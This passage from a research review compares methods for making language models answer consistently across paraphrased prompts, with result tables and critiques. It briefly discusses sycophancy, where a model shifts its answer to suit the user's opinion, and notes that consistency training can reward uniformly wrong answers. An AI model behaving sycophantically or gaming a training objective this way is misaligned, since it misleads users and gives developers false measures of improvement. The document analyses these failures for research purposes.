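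The table shows the average score in percent, with the variance multiplied by 1,000 in brackets.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording (average of three runs) | 48.2 (128) | 51.7 (136) | 63.4 (36) | 53.6 (32) |
| Many wordings, shuffled | 52.2 (114) | 54.8 (124) | 65.8 (31) | 59.9 (33) |
| Many wordings, grouped by example | 50.4 (119) | 54.7 (111) | 64.0 (34) | 56.1 (34) |
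| Grouped, with Prompt-TIES | 50.0 (67) | 54.1 (56) | 64.3 (26) | 55.0 (34) |
| Grouped, with Prompt-DARE | 48.1 (63) | 54.0 (56) | 63.7 (29) | 54.6 (33) |
| PPCL | 52.1 (124) | 51.1 (143) | 65.5 (22) | 56.9 (36) |
| CoIN | 51.0 (119) | 54.5 (130) | 64.3 (35) | 59.4 (30) |

Data methods raised the score most. Shuffling many wordings together gave the highest score in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, a schedule that used one wording per batch did better, at 54.0%. But variance fell by only about 10% in the two small models. Training on many wordings also took several times as many steps as training on one, so some of the gain in score could come from the extra training. However, Sadrieh saw no benefit from longer training in early tests.

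Merging the gradients, by contrast, reduced variance in the two small models by 44% to 50% compared with the grouped training it builds on, but lowered their scores by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

The thesis's appendices suggest a smaller effect. The main results count an example as solved if the overlap with the correct answer reaches 0.375, so a partly matching wrong answer can qualify. When only a perfect score counts, merging reduces the variance by 25% to 35%. When the models must choose between the given options, the reduction is at most 11% and in one case below 1%. Merging may therefore have stabilized how these models write out an answer more than which option they prefer.

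Merging had no clear advantage in the larger models. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. He suggests merging didn't help because LoRA updates are hard to merge entry by entry. But of the four models, only the two larger ones were trained with LoRA, so their size could also be the reason.

### Closer vectors, but not steadier answers

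CoIN did not reliably reduce variance, although it changed the vectors. At the last token of the answer, its cosine gap was between 0.74 and 0.79 in all four models, while the gap for most other methods was close to zero. At the last token of the prompt, CoIN had little or no advantage.

The reason is probably that CoIN takes its vectors from the hidden state at the end of the training text, which includes the correct answer. Two wordings of one example might both end in "yes", while the contrasting examples end in "no". A model can then lower the loss by representing the answer in the text, without representing the two prompts alike. This doesn't help when a user asks a question, because the model has to produce the answer from the prompt alone.

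Sadrieh tested this explanation in the two small models by moving the contrastive loss to the last token of the prompt. The table shows the cosine gap at that token.

| Model | Many wordings, shuffled | CoIN | CoIN applied to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

The new version made the prompts' vectors much more alike, but the variance of the answers stayed the same or rose slightly. The score fell by 0.4 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen, so the choice of token alone does not explain why CoIN failed. This experiment is stronger evidence than the weak correlations between vector measures and answers in Fierro and colleagues' study, because Sadrieh changed the vectors and observed what happened to the answers.

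The result still conflicts with the improvements Yan and colleagues reported. Their use of tasks the model had seen in training can explain at most part of the conflict, because even on familiar tasks, Sadrieh's CoIN version of Llama-3.2-1B had a variance of 0.052, compared with 0.027 for shuffled wordings. Sadrieh also contrasted each example with only two others, while Yan and colleagues used the rest of the batch, which may have given a stronger training signal.

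### Agreement that does not carry over to new tasks

PPCL succeeded on data like its training data but mostly failed on other data. For Llama-3.2-1B, the divergence between wordings on new examples of familiar tasks was 0.024 with PPCL and 0.032 with shuffled wordings. On unfamiliar tasks, it was 0.088 with PPCL and 0.084 with shuffled wordings, so PPCL no longer had an advantage. In the Qwen models, PPCL did not produce the lowest divergence even on familiar tasks.

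Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. PPCL gave it the lowest variance of any method and a score within 0.3 points of the best. But PPCL gave Qwen3-0.6B the highest variance of any method, so a developer would need to test PPCL on a particular model before relying on it.

Data methods have a similar limit. Training Llama-3.2-1B on many wordings instead of one reduced its variance from 0.073 to 0.027 on familiar tasks and wordings, but only from 0.128 to 0.114 on unfamiliar tasks.

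The comparison has its own weaknesses. Sadrieh tested one contrastive method and one regularisation method, adapted both to new conditions, and tuned the weight of PPCL's divergence term on a single model. The significance tests resample the test examples, so they do not account for variation between training runs.

### Training on noisy instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the training instructions instead of paraphrasing them. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in up to 100% of about 123,000 instructions, then tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

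The gains from training on noisy instructions were small. On MMLU with noise in every test instruction, Llama-3.1-70B scored 71.4% after training on clean instructions and 72.8% after training on noisy ones. The other three models gained 0.1 to 0.5 points. Gains on other tests were uneven, and the GSM8K results are hard to interpret. One model scored about 13% on GSM8K when a quarter of the test instructions were noisy but about 45% when all of them were, which suggests a scoring error.

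Shuffling every word of the training instructions did little harm. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.0% on GSM8K after training on the shuffled instructions and 56.0% after training on the originals. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the model can often infer the task from the rest of the input. If so, some of its tolerance for noise may come from paying less attention to the instruction, which would help when the noise is a typing error but hurt when the changed word matters. When they replaced "correct" with "following" in a question about adjective order, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the wrong option.

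### The case for optimising consistency

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should make consistency a general training objective. They propose a function $\phi$ that compares a model's responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to related inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. It equals 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not. One way to use it is to add it to an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}$:

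$$\max_\theta\;\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,y_1,\dots,y_n)\right]$$

For paraphrases, $\phi$ checks whether the answers are equivalent. The same formula covers other faults, such as sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion, so developers could use one training procedure for problems they now treat separately. Pres and colleagues point out that judging whether two responses agree is often easier than writing a correct one, and often requires no answer key. They hope that a model trained on some consistency relations will satisfy others, much as instruction tuning teaches models to follow new instructions.

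In Sadrieh's experiments, the benefits of PPCL and CoIN mostly did not extend to new tasks. But the models tested had at most eight billion parameters, and most of the test answers were short. These results do not rule out broader transfer in larger models or with other training objectives.

### Consistently wrong, or consistent when it should not be

The simplest objection is that a model can become consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one has a probability of 70% under one wording and 10% under another. Answers sampled independently under the two wordings agree 34% of the time. Raising the 10% to 20% increases agreement to 38%, but lowering the 70% to 60% increases it to 42%. Training for agreement alone would therefore favour the wrong answer here, because its probability under the second wording (90%) is higher than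 the right answer's under the first (70%).

Pres and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend combining consistency with ordinary training objectives. That protects the model where developers know the right answers, but it weakens the argument that consistency training can work without them. In the experiments by Qiang and colleagues, most of the improvement came from training on the right answers.

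A measure designed to exclude uniform failure can still improve when a model starts to fail uniformly. Sadrieh's variance leaves out examples that a model gets wrong under every wording. Suppose a model gets one example right under every wording and another right under half of them. The average variance is 0.125. If the model starts to get the second example wrong under every wording, that example is left out and the average falls to zero, although the model has become worse. In one of the thesis's examples, the premise is that a couple got engaged, and the likely consequence is that they planned a wedding. After ordinary training on many wordings, Llama-3.2-1B chose that answer under three of seven wordings. After training with Prompt-TIES, it chose the wrong answer, "They took some time apart", under all seven.

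Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore differences that matter. Qiang and colleagues treat "set a reminder for today at ten am" as a paraphrase of a request to create an alarm. Before PPCL training, their model classified the reminder as a calendar request, which is a reasonable reading. Afterward, it classified the reminder as an alarm, and they count this as a correction. An automatic similarity check had wrongly approved the pair, so the model learned to treat the two requests as equivalent.

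Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training could make models too rigid, and say they do not want models to be perfectly consistent. They also cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training worsened sycophancy in models built for research on such faults.

CoIN's contrasting examples only partly protect against rigidity. They keep the instruction the same and change the input, so they train a model to respond to changes in the input but not to a one-word change in the instruction that alters its meaning. Developers could add training pairs of nearly identical instructions that require different answers, similar to the negated items that BECEL uses for testing.
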